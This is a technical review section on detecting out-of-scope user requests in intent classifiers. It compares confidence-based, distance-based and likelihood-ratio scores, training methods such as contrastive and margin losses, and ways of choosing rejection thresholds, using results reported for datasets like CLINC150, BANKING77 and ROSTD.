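Zhang and colleagues plotted the confidence of their five encoders in the 5-shot banking setting. Near requests scored higher than far ones, and their scores were close to or overlapped with those of in-scope requests. When they trained RoBERTa on all the available examples, its confidence on near requests rose. This fits the account of cross-entropy above and suggests that collecting more examples of the supported intents will not by itself lower the scores of near requests.

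In their test with shared keywords masked, one bill_due request became "i ___ to ___ what day i ___ to ___ my water ___", and RoBERTa still assigned it to bill_balance with a confidence of 0.84. It assigned a request about improving a credit score, reduced to "i'd ___ to make my ___ ___ better", to credit_limit_change with a confidence of 0.86. Both requests are missing more than a third of their words, which makes them unfamiliar input, so these two cases show overconfidence as much as confusion between similar intents.

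A 2026 test by Marín uses support tickets, which a model must assign to one queue from a list. Marín removed each ticket's correct queue from the list, leaving only wrong answers, some of them close to the right one. Softmax confidence distinguished these tickets from tickets whose correct queue was listed with an AUROC of 0.556 in one experiment and 0.514 in another, barely above chance. On CLINC150's written OOD questions, softmax confidence reached 0.963. The energy score of another model, Laya, reached 0.615 on the tickets in the first experiment.

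These ticket figures probably make confidence scores look weaker than they are. The tickets are hard to sort even when the right queue is on the list. The finished ZeroPoint model, which has a different design from the prototype in this experiment, picks the right queue about a quarter of the time in those cases. A model that seldom identifies the right queue is unlikely to detect when it is missing.

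Texts far from the supported subjects don't always get low confidence either. Softmax confidence scored only 0.596 when the OOD texts were film reviews and newsgroup posts. Marín attributes a similar failure of the prototype's own score to the fixed length of its embeddings, which places every text near some option.

### Distance from the uniform distribution

If a classifier has no good answer, its probabilities should be closer to equal. Yilmaz and Toraman (2022), in *D2U*, take this as their starting point and score each request by the distance between its probabilities and the uniform distribution, which gives every intent 1/K. The method needs no further training. Entropy is already a score of this kind, because log K − H is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference, between the probabilities and the uniform distribution. Yilmaz and Toraman tried eight other distances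 and most often got the best results with cross-entropy:

D = −(1/K) × (log p₁ + … + log p_K).

D is the energy score minus the average logit. For the three bank requests, D is 3.05, 2.86 and 1.11, so the near request again scores close to the in-scope one. When one logit is much larger than the rest, D is nearly equal to z_max − z̄, which determines the ranking at very high temperatures.

Their experiments bear this out. They fine-tuned BERT on six intent datasets and measured AUROC:

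| Dataset | Softmax confidence | T = 1,000 | Entropy | D | Best of the eight distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACID (insurance) | 0.909 | 0.918 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| BANKING77 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| CLINC150 | 0.953 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.963 | 0.963 |
| HWU64 (general assistant) | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.809 | 0.803 | 0.815 |
| SNIPS | 0.955 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.963 | 0.963 |
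| TOP (navigation) | 0.742 | 0.732 | 0.742 | 0.732 | 0.744 |

The results for D and the high temperature differ by 0.002 or less on every dataset except BANKING77. Yilmaz and Toraman's claim that their method beats all the other scores on all six datasets is based on the best distance for each dataset, which varies. With D on every dataset, the method loses to entropy on HWU64 and to plain softmax confidence on TOP.

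The OOD requests for every dataset except TOP came from CLINC150's OOD set, so the BANKING77 result comes from a far test. TOP may be the closest to a near test, because its OOD requests are those that annotators marked as unsupported, and one of the two labels is specifically for unsupported navigation requests. Yilmaz and Toraman, though, describe TOP's OOD requests as clearly different in domain. On TOP, the best distance improved on softmax confidence by 0.001.

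In one TOP request, a user asks how many skating rinks are available in the South Pacific tomorrow at 10. BERT assigned the request to a supported intent with near-total confidence. Yilmaz and Toraman acknowledge that their method has difficulty with such cases. When one probability is almost 1, the distribution is about as far from uniform as it would be for a supported request.

Training BERT to give near-uniform probabilities to collected OOD requests raised the AUROC on TOP from 0.732 to 0.974. However, a plain classifier trained to separate in-scope from OOD requests reached 0.973 with the same examples, so most of the improvement on TOP seems to come from the extra data.

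### Separating confused intents

Wu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Revisit Overconfidence for OOD Detection*, try to change how the classifier produces its confidence. They start from two kinds of error. A detector may reject "can you call me a different name" because the classifier splits its probability between change_user_name and similar supported intents. It may also accept "please clean the car windows" as a smart_home request because the training data include "please lock the doors".

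For the rejected requests they propose reassigned contrastive learning. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to place some pairs of requests close together and others far apart. For a pair (i, j) that belongs together, the loss is

−log [exp(sim(h_i, h_j)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(h_i, h_k)/τ)],

where h is an embedding, sim measures similarity, τ is a constant and the sum runs over the other requests in the batch. The loss falls as h_i moves towards h_j and away from the rest.

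Wu and colleagues first train an ordinary classifier and note which pairs of intents it mixes up. They then train a new encoder on batches drawn from those pairs. It learns to bring together requests that have the same intent but got different predictions, and to separate requests that have different intents but got the same prediction. Next, they train the encoder contrastively on all the intents, and then with ordinary cross-entropy.

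To address wrongly accepted requests, they replace the single threshold with one for each intent. They group labelled development requests by predicted intent and choose the threshold that gives the best OOD F1 in each group. In their sample of intents, the single threshold was often badly placed. OOD requests assigned to account_blocked scored above it on average, while genuine bill_balance requests scored below it on average. An intent with no OOD requests in its group keeps the shared threshold, which applies to at least 50 of CLINC150's 150 intents because the dataset has only 100 OOD development requests.

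With an LSTM and softmax confidence on CLINC150, OOD F1 was 0.547. It rose to 0.617 with the contrastive training, 0.644 with the separate thresholds and 0.674 with both. With the energy score instead of softmax confidence, F1 was 0.689 with neither change and 0.753 with both, so for this encoder switching scores improved F1 more than the two changes combined. The complete method with BERT scored 0.820, compared with 0.765 for ADB, the best earlier method in the comparison.

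A count of errors shows what each change contributes:

| Softmax confidence with | In-scope requests rejected | OOD requests accepted | Confusions between supported intents | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither change | 156 | 576 | 290 | 1,022 |
| contrastive training | 122 | 542 | 233 | 897 |
| separate thresholds | 284 | 378 | 234 | 896 |
| both | 229 | 390 | 194 | 813 |

The contrastive training removed only 34 of the 576 wrongly accepted OOD requests. The separate thresholds removed 198 but also rejected 128 more in-scope requests.

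Wu and colleagues tested on CLINC150's OOD set and on held-out intents, but not on a separate near set. Their contrastive training may not help much on such a set. It increased the distance between change_user_name and change_ai_name from 0.53 to 0.90, but both are supported intents. A bank that has no bill_due examples cannot train its encoder to separate bill_due from bill_balance. The training also tightens each intent's cluster, which could leave more space around it, but Zhang and colleagues tried two other contrastive methods on their near and far tests and found no promising improvement on either.

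### Likelihood ratios

The remaining repair starts from the language-model score that Gangal and colleagues compared with softmax confidence on ROSTD and SNIPS. Their model, M, assigns each word a probability based on the words before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole request. But this probability also depends on the request's length and how common its words are. If M gives a long, supported request a log-probability of −24 and the unsupported request "sports scores" −20, then "sports scores" looks more in-scope.

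To correct for this, they train a background model B on the same requests after replacing about half the words at random. B learns general features that survive the damage, such as which words are frequent, but little about how in-scope requests fit together. The detection score is

log P_M(x) − log P_B(x).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that B gives the two requests −36 and −21. Their scores are then 12 and 1, which is the right order.

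Gangal and colleagues tried drawing the replacement words uniformly from the vocabulary, in proportion to word frequency, and in proportion to the square root of that frequency. On ROSTD, the square-root method raised M's AUROC from 0.954 to 0.964, but the other two lowered it to 0.947 and 0.936, although Gangal and colleagues state that likelihood ratios always outperform plain likelihood. On held-out SNIPS intents, all three methods raised the AUROC, the best of them from 0.817 to 0.940.

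Gangal and colleagues also trained a generative classifier that uses the intent labels. It learns P(x | y), the probability of a request given its intent, and sums P(x | y)P(y) over the intents to get the probability of the request. With a background model, it reached an AUROC of 0.982 on ROSTD and 0.958 on SNIPS, the best on each dataset. On SNIPS, its lead over entropy, which scored 0.945, is smaller than the variation between random splits.

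Neither test separates near requests from far ones. The method's design suggests that it would handle near ones poorly, since "what day is my water bill due" consists of words and phrases that appear in the bank requests used to train M, but mostly in damaged form in B's training data. Its ratio could easily be as high as that of a supported question.

A later version uses a general-purpose language model as the background and a copy fine-tuned on in-scope text as M. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) uses this ratio as the baseline for its own detector and finds that the two perform about equally on SNIPS, ROSTD and a set of news categories. All three count as near tests only under that paper's same-dataset definition.

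## Scores taken from distance to known examples

A classifier can become more confident about a request as the request moves away from everything in the training data. The logit for bill_balance, for example, keeps growing as the embedding h moves further in the direction of that intent's weights. A distance score instead measures how far h lies from the embeddings of the training requests. Developers usually still fine-tune the encoder as an intent classifier, but the detector ignores the logits. The detection score is the negative of the distance, so requests that look unfamiliar get lower scores.

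### Four distances

The simplest approach gives each intent k a centre μ_k, the average embedding of its training requests, and measures the Euclidean distance from h to the nearest centre. This treats each intent's cluster as equally wide in every direction, but real clusters are often wide in some directions and narrow in others, for example because customers phrase a question in many ways but always want the same fact.

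Mahalanobis distance takes these widths into account:

D²(h) = min over k of (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k).

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the training embeddings vary around their centres in each direction and how those variations are correlated. Usually all intents share one Σ, which means assuming that every cluster is an ellipsoid with the same shape and orientation. If the variations in different directions are independent, D² is the sum of the squared offsets from the centre, each divided by the variance in its direction.

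Suppose bill_balance is centred at (0, 0) in a two-dimensional embedding. The first coordinate reflects how the user phrases the question and has a variance of 1. The second reflects which fact about the bill the user wants and has a variance of only 0.01, because all the training requests ask for the amount.

| Request | Embedding | Ordinary distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
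| in-scope | (1, 0.1) | 1.00 | 1/1 + 0.01/0.01 = 2 |
| near OOD | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.58 | 0.25/1 + 0.09/0.01 = 9.25 |
| the same near OOD request, another encoder | (0.5, 0.05) | 0.50 | 0.25/1 + 0.0025/0.01 = 0.5 |

The near OOD request is closer to the centre than the in-scope request by ordinary distance, so no threshold can reject the first and accept the second. Mahalanobis distance ranks them correctly, and a threshold of 4 separates them. With the second encoder, however, the near request scores 0.5, and any threshold that accepts the in-scope request also accepts the near one. No distance formula can recover a difference that the encoder has removed, and training on the supported intents does little to preserve differences that don't help tell those intents apart.

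Cosine distance compares only directions:

1 − (h · μ_k) / (‖h‖ ‖μ_k‖).

The vectors (2, 1) and (4, 2) have a cosine distance of zero because they point in the same direction. The score therefore relies on the assumptions that each intent fills a narrow cone around its centre's direction and that the length of an embedding is unrelated to the intent.

The k-nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an utterance's embedding h to its k-th closest training embedding. It doesn't use cluster centres, so a cluster can be curved or in several pieces. Clusters still need to be about equally dense, because one threshold applies to all of them.

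The local outlier factor (LOF) drops that assumption too. Lin and Xu (2019), in *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss*, use it to detect unknown intents. Let d(A, B) be the distance between requests A and B, and k-dist(B) the distance from B to its own k-th nearest neighbour. Then:

- reach(A, B) = max{k-dist(B), d(A, B)};
- density(A) = 1 / (the average of reach(A, B) over the k nearest neighbours B of A);
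- LOF(A) = the average of density(B) / density(A) over the same neighbours.

A local outlier factor (LOF) near 1 means that a request lies in an area about as crowded as its neighbours' areas. For example, if an intent's training requests are about 0.1 apart, a new request 0.3 from its neighbours has a third of their density and an LOF of 3. If the training requests are themselves 0.3 apart, the same distance gives an LOF of 1. LOF makes no assumption about the shape of an intent's cluster, but it can only flag a request that lies in a sparser area than its neighbours do.

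### Mahalanobis distance on Transformer embeddings

Podolskiy and colleagues, whose softmax results appear above, mainly tested Mahalanobis distance. They fine-tuned each encoder once with cross-entropy and compared the two scores. The table includes RoBERTa, which is a Transformer, and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which is an older type of encoder.

| Encoder | Dataset | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, Mahalanobis | FPR95, softmax confidence | FPR95, Mahalanobis |
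|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | CLINC150 | 0.971 | 0.984 | 12.5% | 7.3% |
| RoBERTa | ROSTD | 0.993 | 0.998 | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| RoBERTa | SNIPS | 0.953 | 0.976 | 18.2% | 11.2% |
| CNN | CLINC150 | 0.941 | 0.952 | 24.4% | 27.8% |
| CNN | ROSTD | 0.952 | 0.981 | 32.5% | 7.8% |
| CNN | SNIPS | 0.937 | 0.871 | 20.2% | 37.8% |

With RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance was better on all three datasets, though the difference on SNIPS was smaller than the variation between random splits. With the CNN, it greatly improved detection on ROSTD but worsened it on SNIPS.

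Podolskiy and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's advantage to the geometry of its embeddings. After fine-tuning on CLINC150, the intent centres were at right angles to one another on average and almost equally far from the origin. Each in-scope request pointed nearly the same way as its centre, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. The CNN's centres were closer in direction to one another, with an average similarity of 0.35. RoBERTa's 150 intents therefore occupy only about 150 of the embedding's several hundred directions, and in-scope requests barely vary in the others.

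The OOD requests stood out in those other directions. Podolskiy and colleagues rotated the axes so that Mahalanobis distance became a sum of squared offsets y_i² divided by variances λ_i, sorted from the widest direction to the narrowest. The terms after the 150th were large for OOD requests but not for in-scope ones. Neither RoBERTa before fine-tuning nor the CNN showed this pattern. As in the two-dimensional example, dividing by a tiny variance turns a small offset into a large term. Ordinary distance lacks this division and did far worse.

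A variant with a single centre for all the intents performed about as well as the version with one centre per intent. Much of the detector's success therefore seems to come from detecting requests that fall outside the region shared by all the supported intents, which is a weaker test than checking whether a request fits one of them. A near OOD request could easily fall inside that region. Podolskiy and colleagues had no separate near and far scores to check this, but they describe pairs of similar requests in which only one is supported as the greatest challenge for the method.

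### The covariance with five examples per intent

Mahalanobis distance requires a reliable estimate of the covariance matrix Σ, and a small assistant may not have enough requests to produce one. For RoBERTa's 768-dimensional embeddings, Σ is a 768 × 768 matrix. Talur and colleagues point out that n requests can vary in at most n − 1 directions. ROSTD has 12 intents, so five examples of each make 60 requests, and at least 709 of the 768 directions appear to have no variance.

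Such a matrix has no inverse, because inverting it would mean dividing by zero. The usual substitute is a pseudoinverse, which leaves out the directions with zero variance. But in Podolskiy and colleagues' analysis, directions with little variance were the ones that exposed OOD requests. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the few training requests all have the same second coordinate. The pseudoinverse leaves out that coordinate, so the squared distances become 1 for the in-scope request and 0.25 for the near OOD one, and the near OOD request again appears closer to the training data.

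To check that the covariance, not the encoder, was at fault, Talur and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on five ROSTD examples per intent and then computed the covariance Σ from different numbers of requests. With the 60 training requests, the AUROC was 0.850 and the FPR95 was 75.4%. With about 30,000 requests, which a developer with so few examples would not have, they were 0.989 and 4.9%. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 requests. Fine-tuning the encoder on the full dataset as well raised the AUROC only slightly, to 0.998, so fine-tuning on 60 examples had already produced embeddings that separated most OOD requests from in-distribution ones.

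Their repair is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a simpler one:

Σ_shrink = (1 − α) Σ + α v̄ I,

where v̄ is the average variance over all directions, I is the identity matrix and α is 0.1. Every direction now has at least a tenth of the average variance, so the inverse exists. In the example with estimated variances of 1 and 0, shrinkage changes them to 0.95 and 0.05. The squared distances become 1.25 for the in-scope request and 2.06 for the near OOD one, which is the right order again. The gap is much smaller than the original 2 against 9.25, because the added term treats all directions alike. At α = 1 the score would rank requests by ordinary distance.

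Talur and colleagues repeated each test 20 times with new training examples. These are the AUROCs with five examples per intent:

| Dataset | Requests used for Σ | Uncorrected Mahalanobis | With shrinkage | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, merged into 3 intents | 15 | 0.714 | 0.949 | 0.934 |
| SNIPS, 5 intents | 25 | 0.766 | 0.902 | 0.889 |
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 60 | 0.851 | 0.944 | 0.939 |
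| CLINC150, 150 intents | 750 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.950 |

Shrinkage helps most on the datasets with the fewest requests. CLINC150 with ten examples per intent has 1,500 requests for 768 dimensions, and the score reaches 0.96 with or without shrinkage. On the small datasets, setting every covariance between directions to zero worked nearly as well as shrinkage. The gains over the energy score, which needs no covariance, are smaller than the standard deviation between runs on the first three datasets, and on CLINC150 the energy score is level or slightly ahead. None of these tests measures near and far requests separately.

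### Training that shapes the clusters

Other researchers change the training so that the embeddings suit a distance score better. Lin and Xu argue that cross-entropy only requires the right intent to win, and so leaves clusters loose and close together. They replace it with large margin cosine loss, which comes from face recognition. For a request with correct intent y, the loss is

−log [ exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) / (exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) + Σ exp(s cos θ_j)) ],

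where θ_j is the angle between the embedding and the weight vector of intent j, the sum runs over all the other intents, s is 30 and the margin m is 0.35. Suppose a bill_balance request has a cosine of 0.8 with its own intent and 0.6 with pay_bill, the only other intent. Without the margin the loss is 0.002, and training has almost nothing left to correct. With the margin, 0.8 counts as 0.45, the loss is 4.5, and training continues to pull the request towards bill_balance and away from pay_bill.

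Lin and Xu held out random intents, trained an LSTM on the rest with this margin loss, and applied LOF to its embeddings. On SNIPS, whose seven intents cover different subjects, the margin loss raised OOD F1 from 0.694 to 0.841 with half the intents known and from 0.658 to 0.788 with three quarters known. On ATIS, a set of airline travel queries, it added only one or two points, and F1 fell from 0.696 with a quarter of the intents known to 0.396 with three quarters known. Lin and Xu attribute the fall to the similarity of ATIS intents, which all concern flights and include pairs such as flight and flight_no.

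This is indirect evidence of a near/far gap, and the large differences in size between ATIS intents complicate it. Lin and Xu made larger intents more likely to be known, so when three quarters of the intents are known, few OOD requests remain in the test set, which by itself lowers F1. The small gain from the margin loss is better evidence because both versions were tested on the same data.

In *KNN-Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Domain Intent Classification*, Zhou, Liu and Qiu (2022) argue against tight clusters. Pulling all of an intent's requests together helps if OOD requests lie between intents. But an OOD request can also lie among the requests of a single intent, and then tightening the cluster brings those requests closer to it. They therefore pull each request only towards its k nearest neighbours with the same intent. Their loss has the same form as Wu and colleagues' contrastive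 loss, but it pairs each request with these neighbours and pushes away only requests with other intents.

A batch of 16 or 32 requests would contain few useful neighbours, so the method keeps a queue of 6,500 to 8,000 recent embeddings. Training still includes ordinary cross-entropy, and the method uses the local outlier factor (LOF) to decide whether a request is out of distribution.

Zhou and colleagues also question whether the clusters are Gaussian, as is usually assumed when using Mahalanobis distance. They took embeddings from an earlier contrastive method and tested each dimension within each intent for normality, keeping the half of the dimensions that looked most normal. On average, 57% passed on CLINC150 and 21% on StackOverflow, a set of programming questions. They describe the 57% as the share of intents that are Gaussian, but the calculation in their appendix gives a share of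 dimensions. Either way, the assumption is far from exact, although Podolskiy and colleagues' results show that Mahalanobis distance can work well without it.

On CLINC150's own OOD requests, the new training reached an OOD F1 of 0.764, against 0.701 for ordinary contrastive training with LOF. The choice of neighbours may not have caused the gain. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the queue did, and varying k from 20 to 80 changed F1 by only about a point. LOF's distance measure also made little difference. On BANKING77, with three quarters of the intents known, cosine distance gave 0.674 and Euclidean distance 0.658.

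### A learned boundary around each intent

*Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary* (Zhang, Xu and Lin, 2020) proposes a separate distance threshold for each intent. Its method, ADB, fine-tunes BERT with cross-entropy, computes the centre of each intent and then learns a radius Δ_k around it. The system rejects a request that lies outside every intent's radius and otherwise assigns it to the intent with the nearest centre.

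To learn the radii without any OOD requests, ADB minimises a boundary loss over the N training requests. With y as the intent of request i, the loss amounts to

L = (1/N) × Σ | ‖h_i − μ_y‖ − Δ_y |.

Each request outside its ball increases the radius, and each request inside decreases it by the same amount, so the loss is lowest when the radius equals the median distance from the centre. If five requests lie at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the best radius is 3, and two of the five fall outside. Taken literally, this rule would reject about half of all supported requests and limit F1 on known intents to roughly 0.67. ADB scored 0.886 on CLINC150 with three quarters of the intents known, so the boundaries in the experiments must have been wider than the formula implies.

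The table shows OOD F1 on randomly held-out intents for three methods, all of which use BERT. The column for rejecting everything is calculated from the share of OOD requests in each test set.

| Dataset | Intents known | Reject everything | Margin loss with LOF | ADB | Neighbour training with LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 25% | 0.86 | 0.704 | 0.846 | 0.902 |
| BANKING77 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.695 | 0.784 | 0.836 |
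| BANKING77 | 75% | 0.40 | 0.585 | 0.665 | 0.677 |
| StackOverflow | 25% | 0.86 | 0.493 | 0.909 | 0.927 |
| StackOverflow | 50% | 0.67 | 0.430 | 0.873 | 0.884 |
| StackOverflow | 75% | 0.40 | 0.376 | 0.739 | 0.742 |

Of the tests here, BANKING77 comes closest to testing only near cases, because all its intents concern banking. ADB beat the earlier methods in its paper in every setting, but with a quarter of the BANKING77 intents known, it scored slightly below a program that rejects every request. On CLINC150 its scores were 0.918, 0.887 and 0.839, but that test mixes held-out intents with the dataset's own OOD requests.

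The results in the last column of the table may be hard to reproduce. *DROID* lists the same neighbour-based method at 0.153 on StackOverflow with a quarter of the intents known, while Zhou and colleagues report 0.927. The three other LOF methods in the *DROID* comparison also score 0.37 or less in that setting, which suggests a problem with how LOF was configured, perhaps its threshold.

Later methods adjust ADB's two parts, the embeddings and the boundary radius. DA-ADB, the method in *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection*, changes the embeddings by concentrating training on requests whose distances to the nearest and second-nearest centres are similar. In the *DROID* comparison, its OOD F1 is 0.5 to 2.5 points higher than ADB's. *Effective Open Intent Classification with K-center Contrastive Learning and Adjustable Decision Boundary*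 (2023) changes the radius, expanding it when requests from outside the intent are far from the boundary and shrinking it when they are close.

A ball around one centre fits an intent poorly when users express that intent in two quite different ways, because a radius large enough for both also covers the space between them. Xu and colleagues therefore divide each intent's training requests into two groups with k-means clustering and give each group a centre. They use MiniLM, a small sentence encoder with 22 million parameters, without fine-tuning. The distance is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores covariances between dimensions, and each radius is r = μ + λσ, where μ and σ are here the mean and standard deviation of the distances within the group. The system divides a request's distance from each centre by that centre's radius and rejects the request if every result exceeds 1.

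Their OOD F1 on BANKING77 was 0.940, 0.882 and 0.865 as the share of known intents rose, against 0.866, 0.799 and 0.694 for DA-ADB. On CLINC150 the improvement was only one or two points. Several things weaken the comparison:

- Xu and colleagues used some OOD requests to choose λ, which ADB and DA-ADB do without.
- Their figures for earlier methods are almost all identical to those in *DROID*, although the two papers split the data differently and use different test sets.
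- Their ablations remove the gate or change its encoder, but do not compare two centres with one, so the gain could come from MiniLM or from λ.

The complete system was also much worse than ADB at naming supported intents. With three quarters of the CLINC150 intents known, its F1 on them was 0.663, compared with ADB's 0.890. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small language models that classify accepted requests, which a developer could replace. They did not test near and far requests separately.

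### Two encoders in DROID

*DROID* combines two encoders on the theory that each captures something the other misses. The Universal Sentence Encoder represents general meaning. TSDAE trains on unlabelled sentences with some words deleted or masked, and learns to keep the embedding of each damaged sentence close to that of the original. Both encoders then stay frozen. A small network with about 1.5 million trainable parameters reduces each embedding to 256 numbers, joins the two and outputs a probability for each intent and for an extra OOD class. Its training data includes invented OOD embeddings and questions from a reading-comprehension dataset. *DROID* changes the embeddings, but makes its final decision with a threshold of 0.7 on softmax confidence rather than by measuring distance.

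Its reported OOD F1 is far above the other methods'. On BANKING77 with three quarters of the intents known, for example, it scores 0.912 and ADB scores 0.673. But the test adds CLINC150's 1,200 OOD requests to the held-out intents of every dataset. In this setting, only about 760 OOD requests come from BANKING77. The CLINC150 requests make up roughly 61% of the OOD examples and are mostly far cases, and the single F1 score combines near and far cases.

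The ADB figure may not include those extra requests. It is almost the same as the 0.665 in ADB's original paper, whose BANKING77 test had only held-out intents. If ADB rejected 95% of the added requests and did as well as before on the rest, its F1 would rise to about 0.85, which would remove around three quarters of *DROID*'s lead.

An ablation on BANKING77 supports the choice of encoder more directly, since it appears to use the same test for every version. With 500 outliers of each kind and all the training labels, a TSDAE adapted to CLINC150 text gave OOD F1 scores of 0.956, 0.929 and 0.905 as the share of known intents rose, compared with 0.898, 0.788 and 0.838 for a generic TSDAE. However, the 1,200 added requests also come from CLINC150, so adapting to its text may have made them easier to tell from banking questions without making the encoder better at separating one banking intent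 from another.

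## Choosing the threshold and what to do after a rejection

Developers have to choose the score below which a detector rejects a request, whether it scores requests by confidence or by distance. This choice affects users, but AUROC doesn't measure its effect.

### Thresholds from in-scope requests alone

The simplest method needs no OOD examples. Developers set the threshold so that 95% of a set of in-scope requests pass, as for FPR95. With 500 requests, the threshold falls just above the 25th-lowest score. These requests must not come from the training data. The classifier is usually more confident about examples it was trained on, so a threshold based on them would reject more than 5% of supported requests in use.

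This method controls only the rate of false rejections. How many OOD requests get through depends on the detector. Estimating the threshold also requires enough in-scope validation requests. With 500, the true acceptance rate of a 95% threshold has a standard error of about one percentage point, but with 26 it is over four. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023), a paper about a commercial platform for building company assistants, includes a dataset with only 26 in-scope validation requests, so a 95% threshold would depend on the one or two lowest scores.

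That platform uses a default threshold of 0.2 instead, and few of its customers change it. A fixed threshold is easy to maintain, but the acceptance rate may differ across the platform's more than 100,000 models, which have different intents and training data.

### Thresholds from OOD examples

Developers who have OOD examples can choose the threshold that scores best on a validation set, but they need a way to score it. Zhang and colleagues maximise the sum of in-scope accuracy and OOD recall, which weights the two equally however rare OOD requests are. If one request in ten is OOD, a percentage point of in-scope accuracy represents nine times as many requests as a point of OOD recall, so the sum treats wrongly accepting one OOD request as being as bad as wrongly rejecting nine in-scope requests.

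The choice of OOD examples also matters. In the 5-shot credit card test, RoBERTa's in-scope accuracy fell from 81.2% when tuned for far requests to 64.5% when tuned for near ones, or about 84 more failures among the 500 in-scope requests. BERT's accuracy on the same task was 74.1% either way. The threshold may not explain all of RoBERTa's drop, because Zhang and colleagues selected the learning rate and training length along with it, so the two figures may come from different models. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how many near requests the far-tuned system would have caught, which a developer would need to know to judge whether the stricter setting was worth it.

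OpenAutoNLU, the library by Arshinov and colleagues, tunes its threshold on strings of random letters that it generates, so users don't have to collect OOD requests. Users can then adjust the threshold with a multiplier. But random letters are probably so easy to recognise that a wide range of thresholds would separate them from supported requests. The tuning then gives little guidance about where in that range to set the threshold, and near-OOD requests are likely to score within it.

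The table gives OOD F1 on four intent datasets. AutoIntent is a competing library that needs OOD training examples, and its column shows the better of two settings.

| Dataset | OpenAutoNLU, random letters only | OpenAutoNLU, OOD examples in training | AutoIntent, OOD examples in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | 0.761 | 0.782 | 0.707 |
| MASSIVE (voice assistant) | 0.515 | 0.471 | 0.366 |
| BANKING77 | 0.433 | 0.362 | 0.179 |
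| HWU64 | 0.378 | 0.276 | 0.196 |

Arshinov and colleagues don't give separate scores for each band of closeness, so we can't tell from the table whether near requests caused the low results. They describe four bands, but according to their appendix the test sets contain only three, in equal numbers: held-out intents, requests from another dataset, and random letters. So a third of the OOD test examples are the same kind of text as the text used to set the threshold.

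The small number of OOD examples also lowers precision, and therefore F1. Each test set has about as many OOD examples as examples of one large intent, so OOD examples are probably a small minority in a dataset with dozens of intents. SNIPS has only seven intents, so this should affect it least, and it has the highest scores.

### The mix of near and far requests

An invented example shows the effect of traffic. An assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 1,000 are OOD. Its detector rejects 5% of in-scope requests, 95% of far OOD requests and 50% of near OOD requests. The two columns differ only in their mix of near and far OOD requests.

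| | 900 far, 100 near | 100 far, 900 near |
|---|---|---|
| OOD requests rejected | 905 | 545 |
| In-scope requests rejected | 450 | 450 |
| OOD recall | 90.5% | 54.5% |
| OOD precision | 67% | 55% |
| OOD F1 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Near requests accepted | 50 | 450 |

The detector misses half of all near requests in both columns, but a pooled recall of 90.5% does not show this. A developer who tested on the first mix and deployed on the second would get 455 wrong actions instead of the expected 95.

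### The cost of each error

Suppose a wrong action carries a penalty of 10 points and an unnecessary fallback a penalty of 1. The detector's total penalty is then 1,400 on the first mix and 5,000 on the second. A stricter threshold might reject 20% of in-scope requests, 99% of far ones and 80% of near ones. That would raise the total to 2,090 on the first mix but cut it to 3,610 on the second. The better threshold therefore depends on how common near requests are, which developers can only find out by labelling a sample of real traffic.

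The threshold should also vary by intent, since making a wrong payment does more harm than showing an irrelevant balance. Chow's rule, a standard result in decision theory, is to reject whenever the expected loss from the best action exceeds the loss from rejecting. If the loss is 1 for a fallback, 2 for a wrong balance and 50 for a wrong payment, the assistant should reject a balance request when the chance of error is above 50%, and a payment request when it is above 2%. ADB's learned radii also differ between intents, but they depend on the spread of the training requests, not on the harm a mistake would do.

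Businesses have their own reason to avoid rejections. According to *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, they judge assistants by containment, the share of conversations that the assistant does not pass to a human agent for quality reasons. Every unnecessary hand-off lowers containment, but a conversation still counts as contained if the customer gets a wrong answer and gives up. A company that watched only this figure would therefore set its thresholds too low.

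Prajapati and Pushp (2026), in *Does Personalization Break Trust?*, cite a 2023 study of voice assistants by Baughan and colleagues, which found that accepting input the assistant should have rejected did disproportionate damage to users' trust. This is some evidence for weighting false acceptances more heavily, but it doesn't establish how much more.

### Estimating the risk of a decision

Chow's rule requires the probability that a decision is wrong, and softmax confidence estimates this poorly because a near out-of-distribution request can score 0.97. Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, keep the detector's decision to accept or reject and add a second score that estimates whether the decision is wrong. The system can then pass doubtful cases to a person. Their method, HolUE, combines how clearly the request belongs to one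 intent or to none with how ambiguous its wording seems.

Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026) propose MPRisk, which estimates the risk of each possible error separately, in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*. Suppose the model gives the water bill question a probability of 0.60 for bill_balance, 0.10 for pay_bill and 0.30 for no supported intent. If the system accepts the question as bill_balance, the risk of false acceptance is 0.30 and the risk of picking the wrong supported intent is 0.10. If the system rejects it, the risk of false rejection is 0.70. MPRisk takes a weighted sum of these risks and adds a penalty for rejections that may only reflect a poor-quality embedding.

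The weights could represent a company's real costs, but in their experiments Erlygin and colleagues chose the weights that ranked errors best on validation data. A score tuned this way can detect rare errors poorly. On a set of Yahoo questions where almost all the mistakes were false rejections, it detected false acceptances with an AUROC of 0.20, far worse than chance.

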